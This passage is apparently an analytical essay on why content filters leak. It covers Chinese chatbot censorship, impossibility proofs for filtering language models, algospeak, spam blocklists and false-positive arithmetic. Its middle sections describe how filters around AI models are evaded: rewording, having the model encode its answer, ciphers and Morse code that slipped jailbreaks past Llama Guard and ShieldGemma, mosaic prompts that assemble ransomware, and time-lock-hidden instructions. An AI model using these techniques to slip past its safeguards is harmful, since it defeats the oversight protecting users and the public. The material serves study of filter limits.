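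The researchers then looked for the part of each question that had triggered the filter. Every question that a service had blocked at input, or during Baidu-Chat's search, contained at least one combination of keywords that triggered the filter on its own. A list like WeChat's would behave this way, but so might a classifier that had learned to react to certain names, and tests from outside can't fully distinguish the two. Simple rewording got past the input and output filters for every question they had blocked, but worked only in some cases against blocking after a web search.

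The output filters also acted late. A chatbot sends its answer in small pieces as the model writes, so users don't have to wait, and the first pieces may contain no sign of the sensitive words that follow. By the time a filter acted, the user's machine had already received part or all of the answer. For DeepSeek and Qwen, the interrupted answers were on average almost as long as complete ones. Baidu-Chat sent the whole answer but displayed only part of it, sometimes just a word or two.

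Slides by Ablove and colleagues show how one service handled a question about mass surveillance in China. The service first sent links to Wikipedia, Human Rights Watch and a technology magazine, then an answer that covered street cameras and the detention of Muslims in Xinjiang. The user saw only a warning about inappropriate content, although they found that the links and text were already on the user's machine. Some of the links that services returned in the study led to sites that the Great Firewall blocks in mainland China, including Wikipedia and *The New York Times*.

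The censorship comes from training as well as from these filters. Some models wrote refusals themselves, but a question that drew one did so in only three of five runs on average. When the researchers asked Qwen five times in Chinese why the foreign minister Qin Gang had lost his post, it described a routine change of personnel once and cited reports of an affair the other four times. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that models trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1 also pick up its evasive answers, which suggests that those answers don't come only from a filter around R1. Ablove and colleagues argue that companies add filters because training alone is too unreliable to satisfy strict laws. Their measurements are from March 2025, when the companies were already changing the services.

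### Why a language model widens the gap

On WeChat, a person has to think of a way to disguise a message from the filter, and another person has to be able to understand it. This limits how far the message can depart from ordinary language.

A language model removes much of this limit. Its training text contains misspellings, slang and many languages, so it can interpret a question whose wording matches no entry on a list. A user can also tell it to avoid or replace certain words, and the output filter then checks an answer that doesn't contain them. The user can easily read that answer because they chose the replacements. A sender and a reader on WeChat would have had to agree on a code beforehand, but here the same person gives the model the code in the question and reads the answer.

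A filter works better after the model has decoded the text. When Ablove and colleagues disguised a name in a question to Kimi, the service still searched the web for the real name. The search returned pages about that person, and Kimi then blocked the question. The disguise failed because the model had removed it before the service checked the search. This placement doesn't help with the answer, though, because the model can disguise its text again before the output filter checks it.

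The company could replace the word list with a second language model that checks the question and the answer together. This filter might detect that the user had asked for odd wording and decode the answer. To do this reliably, it would need to decode disguised text about as well as the main model does, and the company would have to pay to run it on every conversation. A smaller filter would be cheaper, but the main model could then decode some messages that the filter could not. The proofs in the next section concern filters that are weaker in this way.

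## What has been proved about the limits of filtering

The filters described so far failed because their designers overlooked a spelling, a synonym or a stage of processing, and better engineering could have closed many of those gaps. Computer scientists have proved that no engineering can close some others. The oldest of these proofs is about computer viruses and is only a few lines long.

Fred Cohen defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself. Suppose a perfect detector, D, correctly reports whether any program is a virus. *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) describes a program that begins by running D on itself. If D reports a virus, the program does nothing more, so it isn't a virus. If D reports no virus, the program infects others, so it is a virus. D is wrong in both cases, so a perfect detector can't exist.

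Cohen concluded from this that any given virus can be detected, but that somebody can always write a new virus to get past a given detector. His sample virus put 1234567 in the first line of every infected file. A scanner could look for that line, but the virus's author could evade it by changing the line to 123456. Cohen suggested accepting some missed viruses and some false alarms to catch many viruses. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, concluded that the only provably safe policy was for users to share nothing, which he thought unacceptable for anyone who wants to benefit from other people's work.

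Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, warns against overstating Cohen's theorem. Any detector that always gives an answer must be wrong about some programs, but it could still be right nearly all the time. The theorem is about the worst case, the hardest input anyone could construct. Antivirus customers care more about average performance, the share of mistakes on the files that actually arrive. But average performance is a poor guide against an adaptive attacker, who can reuse any input that gets through.

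### Filters that judge meaning

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar argument about language models. It distinguishes syntactic filters, which check whether a text contains certain patterns, such as slurs on a banned list, from semantic filters, which check what the text means, such as whether it gives instructions for committing a crime.

Glukhov and colleagues begin with Rice's theorem, which dates from 1953. It establishes that no algorithm can tell correctly, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs share that property or none has it. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable. Language models read and write programs, so a company that wants its model never to write malware needs a filter that works out what a program does, and no filter can always get this right. They concede that the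 theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has, and that it applies only to programs, which are a minority of what people ask chatbots for.

Their next argument also covers ordinary text of limited length. Suppose a user asks the model to write its answer in a code that the user can reverse. The coded answer gives this user the same content as the plain one, so a semantic filter ought to treat the two alike. But an output filter has no way to tell which code the user has in mind, and some code turns any given forbidden text into any given harmless one, so every harmless text might be a forbidden text in code. A filter that accounts for this possibility has to treat all texts the same way. In the words of the later conference version, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, "either nothing is permissible, or everything is".

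The phrase "some code" is the weak point, because a code designed to turn one particular poem into one particular set of instructions has to contain those instructions, so a user who already has the code learns nothing from the model. Glukhov and colleagues note that real attackers would use a general-purpose code such as encryption, because they don't know in advance which outputs the filter permits. Encrypted text usually looks like gibberish, and a filter could block it for that reason alone.

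The same paper also describes an attack that works against syntactic filters, called a mosaic prompt. Ransomware is a program that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, but its individual functions also appear in legitimate software. A user can ask for each function in a separate conversation and then assemble them into ransomware. A filter that examines one conversation at a time allows them all, because each contains only permitted requests and answers.

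Even if a filter permitted only two outputs, such as "yes" and "no", a user could still ask about a forbidden text one binary digit at a time. At eight digits per character, a page of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 questions, so a limit on the number of questions would make this attack impractical. Mosaic prompts also require the user to know how the pieces fit together. The letters of the alphabet are enough to write any forbidden text, but someone who gets them from a model doesn't learn how to arrange them. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the practical risk has to be judged case by case.

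### Filters that are faster than the model

In the argument about codes, the user and the model share a secret that the filter lacks. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a result that needs no shared secret and in which the forbidden prompts look entirely ordinary.

The set-up has three parts. The first is a powerful, untrusted model that produces harmful output in response to some prompts. The second is the innocent-prompt generator, a simple program that represents ordinary users and produces a wide variety of prompts, none of which lead to harm. The third is an input filter. Its developers may train it by trying prompts on the model, but they can't look inside the model. The filter must let nearly all the innocent prompts through, since otherwise it could succeed by blocking everything, and it must run much faster than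 the model.

Ball and colleagues defend the last condition by arguing that a filter as powerful as the model could replace the model, and somebody would then have to make the filter safe too. Real filters tend to be small. The conference version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of Llama Guard 4, which has about 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), far fewer than the largest models.

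The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which Rivest and colleagues introduced in 1996 as a way to send messages into the future. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) compares such a puzzle to a box that nobody can open until a set time has passed. To make one, the sender multiplies two large prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and publishes the product *n* together with a starting number *r*. The solution comes from squaring *r* over and over, *t* times in all, and keeping only the remainder after division by *n*:

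r^(2^t) mod n

As far as anyone knows, a person without *p* and *q* has to carry out all *t* squarings. Extra computers don't help, because each squaring starts from the result of the one before. The sender can instead replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). For example, if p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, squaring ten times and taking the remainder after division by 77 each time gives 16. The sender divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 6 × 10 = 60, gets a remainder of 4, and calculates 2^4 = 16. With large primes and a large *t*, the sender finishes almost at once and everyone else has to wait. The solution can serve as the key to a locked message.

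Theorem 1 applies to any sufficiently varied generator of innocent prompts. For each one, there are a model and a generator of adversarial prompts that make the model produce harmful output, and no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell the adversarial prompts from the innocent ones. The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which nobody has proved.

The proof works like hiding a message in a friendly letter. The writer makes many choices that hardly matter, such as whether to begin with "Dear" or "Hello". A friend who knows where to look could read a message in those choices, although any innocent person might have written the same letter. In the proof, the choices carry a locked box that takes time to open. Ball and colleagues designed their model to look for a box in every prompt, open it, and follow the instructions inside. The filter has to decide before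 it could open the box, and an unopened box looks just like the random variation in ordinary writing.

This is a stronger kind of result than Cohen's. His argument produces a new virus for each detector, and the detector's author can then add that virus to a list. Ball and colleagues construct a model and prompts that defeat every sufficiently fast filter at once, including filters that nobody has written yet, and an attacker can generate the prompts quickly. Two further theorems cover a model that cooperates with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key, in which case even a filter with more computing time than the model can fail.

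Theorem 4 applies to output filters. For any model, there is a second model of similar speed whose outputs are harmful by some measure, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's outputs. This holds even if the filter runs longer than the model. Ball and colleagues have in mind outputs that cause harm only when somebody acts on them, such as a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients.

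This theorem depends heavily on how it measures harm. In the proof, an output counts as harmful if it contains a locked box with harmful contents, and the lock is set so that no efficient filter can open the box. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. In the 2026 version, they conclude that an output filter fails if it has less computing power than whoever uses the output. Someone who wants forbidden instructions from a chatbot has to be able to read them, so a filter with as much time as the user could read them too, unless the user and the chatbot share a secret.

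Ball and colleagues conclude from these theorems that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment, so a developer can't build a capable model without regard to safety and rely on a weaker external program to decide what is harmful. They are arguing against a proposal by Bengio and others to use a "Scientist AI", a system that explains the world but pursues no goals, to check the actions of other AI systems. Bengio's group had accepted that such a checker must be as intelligent as the system it oversees. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then still use the untrusted system. One possible answer is that the two systems do different jobs. A model that has learned only to judge whether a text is dangerous can't serve as a chatbot, even if it is just as large.

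### How far the proofs apply to real models

No developer would deliberately build a chatbot that searches every prompt for locked boxes and obeys what it finds. In the 2025 paper, Ball and colleagues grant that their models behave in a contrived way, but reply that cryptographers have often seen artificial-looking weaknesses lead to real attacks. Their example is a flaw in contracts on Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs. Experts regarded it as a theoretical edge case until 2016, when an attacker used it to steal over $60 million. A single example doesn't show how often contrived weaknesses lead to real attacks.

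Quanta Magazine reported that the results should hold for any filter-based system. *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture that Gluch gave at MIT, more carefully explains that the theorem guarantees a malicious replacement exists for every honest model, but does not establish that users can jailbreak the honest model. The result therefore matters most to people who must filter a model without knowing what is inside it, such as regulators or companies that buy access to another firm's model. They need a filter that works for every possible model, including malicious ones. Ball and colleagues argue on these grounds that government auditors should be able to inspect models' weights, the learned numbers inside them.

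Marinov and Fitzgerald's version of the theorem covers only filters that are much faster than the model. If the model takes about *t* steps per token (a word or part of a word), the filter must take far fewer than t^ε steps, where ε is some constant between 0 and 1. If ε were one half and the model took a trillion steps, the theorem would cover only filters that take far fewer than a million. It would not cover a filter a hundred times faster than the model, which would still take ten billion steps.

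For the 2026 version, Ball and colleagues also tested two small filter models on 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. Meta's Llama Guard 2 let 34 percent through and Google's ShieldGemma 79 percent. When the researchers encoded the prompts in five simple ways, such as Morse code, Llama Guard 2 let through 66 to 88 percent, depending on the code, and ShieldGemma 78 to 92 percent. According to Quanta Magazine, a separate team led by Jaiden Fairoze used a simple letter cipher to get forbidden requests past the filters around Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and the models decoded the requests and answered them.

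These experiments confirm that a small filter can miss what a larger model understands, as the rewording tests on Chinese chatbots had suggested. They don't test the theorem, because none of these codes is a time-lock puzzle. A developer can train a filter to recognise Morse code, but the theorem concerns prompts that a fast filter can't recognise however much it is trained.

### Assumptions that a designer can drop

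The most direct way to avoid the limit in Theorem 1 is to use a filter about as powerful as the model. Marinov and Fitzgerald point out that the theorem doesn't rule this out, though attackers might still find inputs that the filter misclassifies. This approach also requires some trust in the model, because a model that shares a secret with the attacker can defeat a stronger filter too.

A filter can also read the model's internal state, as some deployed classifiers do. A model that decodes a disguised prompt has to work with its contents, so a filter that reads the model's internal state doesn't have to decode the prompt itself. Ball and colleagues' proofs cover only filters that see the model from outside. Glukhov and colleagues left internal methods out of their analysis because they thought a model's internal state could at best be a proxy for whether its output is permissible, with errors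 that an attacker could exploit. *Hiding Capabilities in AI Models* (Schneier, 2026) points to a proof that a model's builder can hide abilities in it that are hard to find even with full access to its weights.

A filter may also be allowed to abstain instead of classifying an input. Marinov and Fitzgerald describe a 2020 method for this by Goldwasser and others. Given a new input, the method looks for two rules that give the same answers on all the training examples but different answers on this input. If it finds such a pair, the training examples don't determine the answer, and the classifier abstains. Under certain assumptions, including that the correct rule is among those the method considers, the classifier rarely abstains on ordinary inputs and rarely gives a wrong answer on adversarial ones. Abstaining wouldn't stop the prompts in Theorem 1. A fast filter can't tell them from innocent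 prompts, so it would have to abstain on the innocent ones just as often.

Later papers have extended the pessimistic results. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) applies Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about statements that a formal system can neither prove nor disprove, to the rules that guard an AI system. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) begin by observing that safety training usually makes harmful outputs less likely but not impossible. They put several kinds of filter around current models and gave the filters increasing amounts of computation. The rate of harmful output fell at first, then levelled off above zero for every model and filter they tried. However, they identified harmful outputs with a keyword rule, which produces false positives and false negatives, so the level at which the rate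 settled is uncertain.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) lists Ball and colleagues' theorems among several obstacles to any general guarantee of safety, but allows that narrower problems may be solvable under restricted conditions. It also cites Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) on prompt injections that manipulate the context of a request. Classifiers did little better than chance at detecting these attacks. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that any fixed policy will either let such attacks through or block legitimate requests, because the same request can be proper in one context and harmful in another.

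Ball and colleagues end the 2026 version of their paper by demanding that developers invest at least as much in safety as in capability. Their theorems support this for a developer who wants a guarantee against every possible attack on an unknown model. A company that only wants to stop most misuse of a model it trained itself can use a filter that needs fewer resources, as long as getting past it takes more effort than attackers are willing to spend.

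## Cost and speed: when a list falls behind and when it holds

A sender who notices that a denylist is blocking an item can replace that item, and the list won't block the replacement until its operator finds and adds it. A list that catches every unwanted message today can therefore miss most of next week's, even if the operator made no mistakes.

### How much a late list can cover

Suppose a sender uses an item, such as a web address, for a time L, and the operator lists it after a delay d. The list then covers at most this share of the item's life:

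(L − d) / L

If listing an address takes longer than the fraudster uses it, the list covers none of the address's life. An operator who takes a day to list an address covers 90 percent of its life if the fraudster uses it for ten days, and none if the fraudster changes addresses daily. The share of harm prevented can be smaller than the share of the address's life covered, since many victims may click on a link soon after they receive it.

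Google changed Safe Browsing, its denylist of dangerous websites, because of this problem. Until 2024, its Chrome browser's standard setting checked sites against a copy of the list on the user's device, which Chrome updated every 30 to 60 minutes. Google (2024) reported that most unsafe sites by then existed for less than ten minutes.

Even if Google had listed every site the moment it went live, the copies of the list on devices would have been too old. If a site lasts ten minutes and a device updates its copy every 30, the chance that an update arrives while the site exists is one in three. Such an update comes, on average, halfway through the site's life, so the device's copy includes the site for an average of 1/3 × 1/2, or about 17 percent, of its life. With hourly updates, the average is about 8 percent.

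Google's *Browse safely with real-time protection on Chrome* applies the ten-minute figure to the "average" malicious site, while a news story carried by Vulners, a security database, applies it to 60 percent of phishing domains. These claims differ because a few sites that survive for months could raise the average far above ten minutes without changing how long most sites last. The calculation depends only on the weaker claim about most sites. The old list could still protect people from the minority that lasted longer.

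Chrome now checks sites it doesn't recognise against a list on Google's server, which can be longer than one stored on a phone. To keep Google from learning what each user reads, Chrome sends an encrypted, shortened fingerprint of the address through a relay run by another company, Fastly. The relay hides the sender from Google and can't read the query itself.

This removes the wait for an update, but d still includes the time Google takes to discover a site. If discovery takes four minutes, the list covers at most 60 percent of the life of a site that lasts ten minutes. An optional setting adds machine learning models that assess sites not yet listed, though attackers adapt to classifiers too.

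### Banned hashtags on Instagram

In 2012 Instagram began blocking searches for some hashtags that promoted eating disorders. Chancellor and colleagues (2016), in *#thyghgapp*, studied 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that many users had switched to misspellings of the restricted tags, and that the misspellings became more complicated over time. Participation and support for eating disorders were 15 to 30 percent higher in the groups that used the variants. Posts under the variants also discussed self-harm, isolation and suicide more often than those of the larger community, according to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016).

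The evidence doesn't fully support that headline. People who learned a new misspelling were probably already more committed than the rest, so the ban may have separated them from other users without making anyone worse. The study shows that the ban failed to break up the community, but it can't show how many people gave up looking when their search returned nothing.

Hashtags should be easier to police than ordinary words. Readers find posts by searching for an exact string, so users have to agree on a misspelling, and a moderator can search for it too, though the operator has to keep looking for new spellings, which users can adopt without effort. The Georgia Tech team suggested leaving the tags searchable and showing anyone who selected a tag links to organisations that offer help, which would give users less reason to invent variants.

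Users had reasons other than evasion to vary their spellings. *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) examined over two million Instagram posts and found that altered spellings became more frequent and moved further from the originals. Newcomers drove this change by adopting the most extreme spellings when they joined. Unusual spellings can signal group membership, which gives users a reason to keep changing words even when no list contains them.

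### Guessing at a list on TikTok

Instagram users could test a hashtag by searching for it. Users of TikTok and similar video services often don't know whether a list exists. Many still use "algospeak", altering or replacing words to avoid automated moderation. BBC's *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025) gives the examples of "unalived" for killed and "seggs" for sex. YouTube told the BBC it has no list of banned words, and Meta and TikTok also denied using one. But creators have some reason for doubt, because social media companies have quietly limited the reach of some material in the past, sometimes contradicting their public statements.

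Creators have to infer the rules by reading the published guidelines, copying one another, and looking for words that their removed or unpopular videos have in common. But a video can also be unpopular because it is dull. According to the University of Illinois' *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (2024), there are no public statistics on TikTok's moderation that would show whether a video was suppressed. In the study, the people who most feared suppression came mainly from marginalised groups.

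*Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* (Zhao, 2026) measured how creators act on such guesses. Zhao collected 200,913 videos in which Chinese creators retell film plots. They came from 96 YouTube channels, 73 of which also operated on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Zhao used a program to read the captions and a language model to look for words in which Latin letters had replaced Chinese characters, then checked the model's suggestions by hand and compiled a dictionary of 2,067 altered terms. The method undercounts because it ignores emojis and code names.

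About 80 percent of the channels altered words, but only 15 percent of the videos contained an alteration. Creators altered words about killing most often, yet even those appeared in their ordinary form about 94 percent of the time. This fits better with creators taking precautions against a rule they aren't sure about than with a strict list that blocks every caption containing such a word.

Some creators check their scripts with commercial tools advertised as flagging sensitive words. Zhao ran two of these tools on a sample of the captions after restoring the original words. Together they flagged only 61 of the 171 terms that creators had altered, and creators had left most of the flagged terms unchanged. A Douyin vice president called the circulating lists of forbidden words rumours and said that the restrictions applied only to e-commerce. Zhao concludes that creators' beliefs about moderation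 influence their language more than what the platform removes.

Creators were more selective about which words they altered when a rule was public. Chinese advertising law forbids absolute claims such as "the best". In videos with a paid advertisement, creators altered superlatives and similar words 3.0 percent of the time, compared with 2.2 percent in other videos that the same channels posted on the same days. They altered words about drugs and the police less often in the videos with advertisements than in the others.

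People also use substitutes to spread material that platforms have good reason to remove. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) examined potentially harmful videos involving teenagers on Douyin and Kwai, another Chinese video service. At least 11 percent of the videos had coded terms in their titles, captions or speech.

### Whether substitutes reach the same audience

It is hard to tell whether algospeak helps a video. Tubefilter reports a test by Accelerate Change, a US nonprofit, in which influencers either said words about voting aloud or held up handwritten signs. The spoken versions received 65 percent fewer views. TikTok denied suppressing them. The Martlet's *TikTok language’s impact on the way we discuss serious issues is dangerous* summarises a different explanation from a book by the linguist Adam Aleksic, that viewers may find emojis and odd wording more interesting than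 plain speech. A handwritten sign might attract attention for the same reason, so the view counts alone can't prove that TikTok was filtering words. Among the channels in Zhao's study that he could match to Douyin, those with more followers or likes did not alter significantly more words.

Substitutes can also make a video worse. Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023), in *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, concluded from interviews that algospeak helps creators avoid penalties but often gets in the way of making good videos. Alex Pearlman, a comedian with millions of followers, told the BBC that TikTok removed several of his videos about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein in one day. He began to call Epstein "the Island Man", but found that much of the audience wouldn't know whom he meant. The film channels avoid this problem by altering only the caption, so viewers still hear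 the original word.

In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) tried to measure the trade-off between hiding a message and keeping it understandable. They took 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and disguised the most important words in each, one after another, in seven ways, which produced 700 altered sentences. They then asked seven language models whether each sentence was misinformation, and in a separate test asked them to recover the original words. The table gives results for one model, GPT-4o-mini, estimated from curves that the researchers fitted to its answers.

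| Type of disguise | Disguised words at which half the sentences escape detection | Disguised words at which the model recovers only half the originals |
|---|---|---|
| Code words | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Emojis | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Paraphrase | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| Abbreviations | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Respelling as another real word | 4.2 | 4.6 |

With code words, emojis and paraphrases, the model became unable to interpret the messages well before it stopped detecting misinformation in them. Respelling a word as another real word left a narrow range in which most messages escaped detection and the model could still interpret them. Misspellings that weren't real words stayed readable, but the model flagged more than 80 percent of the sentences with five such misspellings.

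The experiment used language models in place of human readers, and the models had no chance to learn the code, whereas millions of people already know what "unalive" means. Fillies and colleagues expect people with more shared knowledge to understand more heavily disguised words, so their figures best describe new code words. As a code word becomes popular, more readers understand it, but moderators also have more examples to learn from. Some TikTok creators believe moderators have already learned the common respellings, and these creators have moved on to invented words, emojis, gestures and whispering.

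### Items that cost money to replace

Suppose a listed item earns its sender an amount v per hour until the operator lists it after d hours, and a replacement costs c. Replacing it pays only if

v × d > c

A new hashtag costs almost nothing, so the sender can keep switching to new ones however fast the operator lists them. But if a mail server's address earns a spammer £2 an hour and a new one costs £10, the operator has five hours to list it before the spammer makes a profit. The operator can prevent that profit by listing addresses faster or by listing something that costs more to replace. Payment accounts, covered in a later section, cost even more.

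Spam filters apply this idea to IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the internet. A spammer can write anything in a message's "From" line, but the IP address is hard to fake because the receiving server exchanges data with the machine at that address.

The filter looks the address up in a DNS blocklist, a denylist that works through the domain name system, the service that turns website names into IP addresses. *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (Levine, 2010) describes the procedure. If a machine at 192.0.2.99 connects, the receiving server reverses the four numbers, adds the name of the list, and looks up the result, for example 99.2.0.192.list.example, as if it were a website name. If the address is listed, the server gets a coded reply, usually 127.0.0.2, and if not, it gets a reply that no such name exists. The server can refuse a connection from a listed address before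 it receives any text, so rewording the message doesn't help the spammer.

Ramachandran and Feamster (2006), in *Understanding the Network-Level Behavior of Spammers*, collected spam at their own domain and found that about 80 percent of it came from addresses on at least one of eight such lists. Spammers had also made new addresses cheaper by taking over other people's computers. They sent only a few messages from each, so many machines had finished before anyone reported them. List operators responded by listing whole ranges of addresses that internet providers assign to homes, since few households need to run a mail server. Operators also have to list ranges under IPv6, the newer numbering system, because each household typically gets at least 2^64 addresses, or about 18 billion billion.

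Listing a range of addresses also blocks innocent people who use them, as does listing a server that many companies share. An address may still be on a list when a new owner takes it over. ORDB, a list of badly configured mail servers, caused one of the worst failures after it had closed. It shut down in December 2006, but in March 2008 it began to answer every query as though the address were listed, and servers that still consulted it rejected all their incoming mail.

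### Known images of child abuse

A list can also hold because the set of items it covers is closed. Technology companies use lists of fingerprints to find photographs and videos of child sexual abuse that investigators have already identified. The companies can share the fingerprints without sharing the photographs or videos.

PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009, makes a fingerprint from an image's appearance. An ordinary file fingerprint would be easy to evade, because it changes completely if somebody alters one pixel. PhotoDNA converts the image to shades of grey, scales it to a standard size, divides it into a grid and records how the brightness changes within each square. The resulting fingerprint changes little when someone compresses or resizes the image. The program compares it with the fingerprints on the list and reports a match if the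 difference is small enough.

This is a form of normalisation, and it works better here than it does on language, because a person looking for a particular photograph wants that photograph, whereas a fraudster can reword an offer. Hardly anyone has an innocent reason to send a listed image, so the list can be strict without blocking much else. Old images also circulate for years. If an image circulates for ten years and investigators list it after one, the list can cover the remaining nine.

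Facebook examined the material of this kind that it had reported to the US authorities in October and November 2020, and found that more than 90 percent was identical or visually similar to material it had reported before. Copies of six videos made up more than half. These figures probably overstate the share of old material, because a company that searches for known images will find mostly known images.

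A new photograph matches nothing on the list until an investigator has seen it. Image generators widen this gap because they can produce unlimited new abuse images. Fingerprints can also miss altered copies of known images. *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (Jain, Crețu and de Montjoye, 2022) showed that a program could alter more than 99.9 percent of test images enough to avoid a match while preserving their visual content. The tests covered fingerprinting methods similar to PhotoDNA, not PhotoDNA itself. Lists of known images therefore work mainly because many offenders share copies without altering them.

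### Why a leaky filter can still serve a censor

The political scientist Margaret Roberts argues in *Censored* (2018) that a government's filter can work even if some people can get past it. Most people have limited interest in politics and plenty of other things to read, so a slow page or a missing search result is enough to send them elsewhere. She calls this "friction" and compares it to a tax on information. Friction also provokes less anger than open punishment, because people may not notice the censorship. It works less well when a government suddenly blocks something that people use every day. When China blocked Instagram in 2014, many users learned to get around the firewall and could then read other banned sites.

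Chen and Yang (2019) complicate this argument in *The Impact of Media Censorship*. They gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Access alone did not lead the students to seek out politically sensitive news, but a temporary incentive to read it did, and they kept reading after the incentive ended. The result supports Roberts's view that most people won't make much effort to evade a filter. But it also suggests that many of them stay away from banned news because they have little interest in it, not because of the filter, at least until something shows them its value.

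Fast deletion can add to friction. *Tracking and Quantifying Censorship on a Chinese Microblogging Site* (Zhu, Phipps and colleagues, 2012) followed more than 3,500 Weibo users whose posts censors often deleted, checking each account once a minute. *The Velocity of Censorship* (Zhu, Phipps and colleagues, 2013) analysed 2.38 million posts from the same project. Weibo most often deleted a post between five and ten minutes after it went up. Almost 30 percent of deletions came within half an hour and over 90 percent within a day.

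Besides matching words, Weibo's censors could trace reposts. Each repost links to the original, so censors who found one copy could find the others, and Weibo usually deleted a whole chain of reposts within minutes. Users could avoid this by retyping the post, but that takes more effort than reposting it. Censors also went back to search for words they had missed. One insulting name for China, written with a substituted character, appeared in 14 deleted posts on 22 August 2012 and in no more than six on any other day that month.

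Like WeChat, Weibo sometimes hid blocks from the users they affected. It held some posts for a manual check while telling the user that the servers were slow, and showed others only to their author.

Zhu and colleagues concluded that the censorship kept sensitive topics from spreading. Most topics lasted two or three days and rarely moved beyond the users who regularly discussed sensitive subjects. For example, a report of a forced abortion peaked among those users on 3 August and had disappeared by 7 August. It barely appeared in a sample of Weibo's public posts that was about 17 times larger.

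That evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion, and the speed of deletion is much better established than its effect. Many uncensored topics also fade within a few days, and the researchers didn't compare them with censored ones. Weibo also seems to have filtered the public sample. The researchers thought this affected only topics that had long been sensitive, but if they were wrong, a topic could have spread widely without appearing in the sample.

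Punishment adds to the effect of these obstacles. In Chen and colleagues' survey of Weibo users, 61 percent said they censored themselves to avoid temporarily or permanently losing their accounts, and 48 percent to avoid a police summons. The respondents volunteered for a survey about censorship, so the percentages may not hold for other users.

Fast deletion also needs people. *Toward automatic censorship detection in microblogs* (2014) cites an estimate that Weibo would need up to 4,200 censors working eight-hour shifts. That is roughly the number needed to read all 70,000 posts a minute, with 1,400 censors on duty at any time and each reading 50 posts a minute. A keyword list reduces this work by selecting the posts for censors to read first. The list can miss many variants and still be worth maintaining, because the censors who read the selected posts can recognise new wording, trace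 the reposts and add what they learn to the list.

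## How stricter lists block innocent text

An operator whose list misses too many variants can add entries or broaden existing ones, but either change usually blocks more innocent text too. In April 1996 the profanity filter at AOL, an American internet provider, stopped people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because the second to fifth letters of its name spell an obscene word. Programmers call this kind of error the Scunthorpe problem.

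Matching only whole words would stop a filter from blocking Scunthorpe's residents, but users could then evade it by joining an obscene word to the next one. This fix also doesn't work for a filter that deletes spaces to catch disguised words, because deleting them removes the word boundaries. The operator can instead list exceptions, such as Scunthorpe, but then has to foresee innocent uses as well as harmful ones.

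Blocking whole words also catches innocent text, because many of those words have an innocent meaning. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is a question about stopping a program written in the Python language.

### False positives when harm is rare

Suppose a language model service receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter blocks 99 percent of the harmful prompts and 1 percent of the innocent ones. It therefore blocks 99 harmful prompts and 9,999 innocent ones, so only about 1 percent of the blocked prompts are harmful.

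If the operator can cut the false positive rate to 0.1 percent without missing more harmful prompts, the filter blocks about 1,000 innocent prompts, and 9 percent of the prompts it blocks are harmful. To raise that share to half, the operator would have to cut the rate to about 0.01 percent, or one innocent prompt in 10,000.

If *b* is the base rate, *t* the share of harmful items that the filter catches and *f* its false positive rate, the harmful share of what it blocks is

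b × t / (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

The table shows the results of this formula for a filter that catches 99 percent of harmful items, using the approximate base rates for spam and phishing given earlier.

| What the filter looks for | Base rate | Harmful share of blocks if f = 1% | Harmful share of blocks if f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 50% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Phishing | 2% | 67% | 95% |
| Harmful prompts in the example | 0.01% | 1% | 9% |

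A list can block 1 percent of innocent prompts even if every entry looks reasonable. This happens if each of 1,000 entries matches one innocent prompt in 100,000 and no two entries match the same prompt. Under the same assumptions, a library of 10,000 keywords, the minimum in the Chinese standard for language model services, would block 10 percent.

The filter in the example misses one harmful prompt. Suppose a new entry would catch it, but would also match one in 1,000 of the innocent prompts that still get through. Adding the entry would block about 990 more innocent prompts to stop one harmful one, which is worthwhile only if the harmful prompt would do more than 990 times as much damage as a wrong block. The filter as a whole blocks 101 innocent prompts for each harmful one it stops. Later entries tend to have worse ratios because operators usually start with the words that harmful messages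 use most. Eventually the next entry would do more damage than it prevents, and the operator has to stop adding entries even if harmful variants still get through.

### Refusals at a cyber-defence competition

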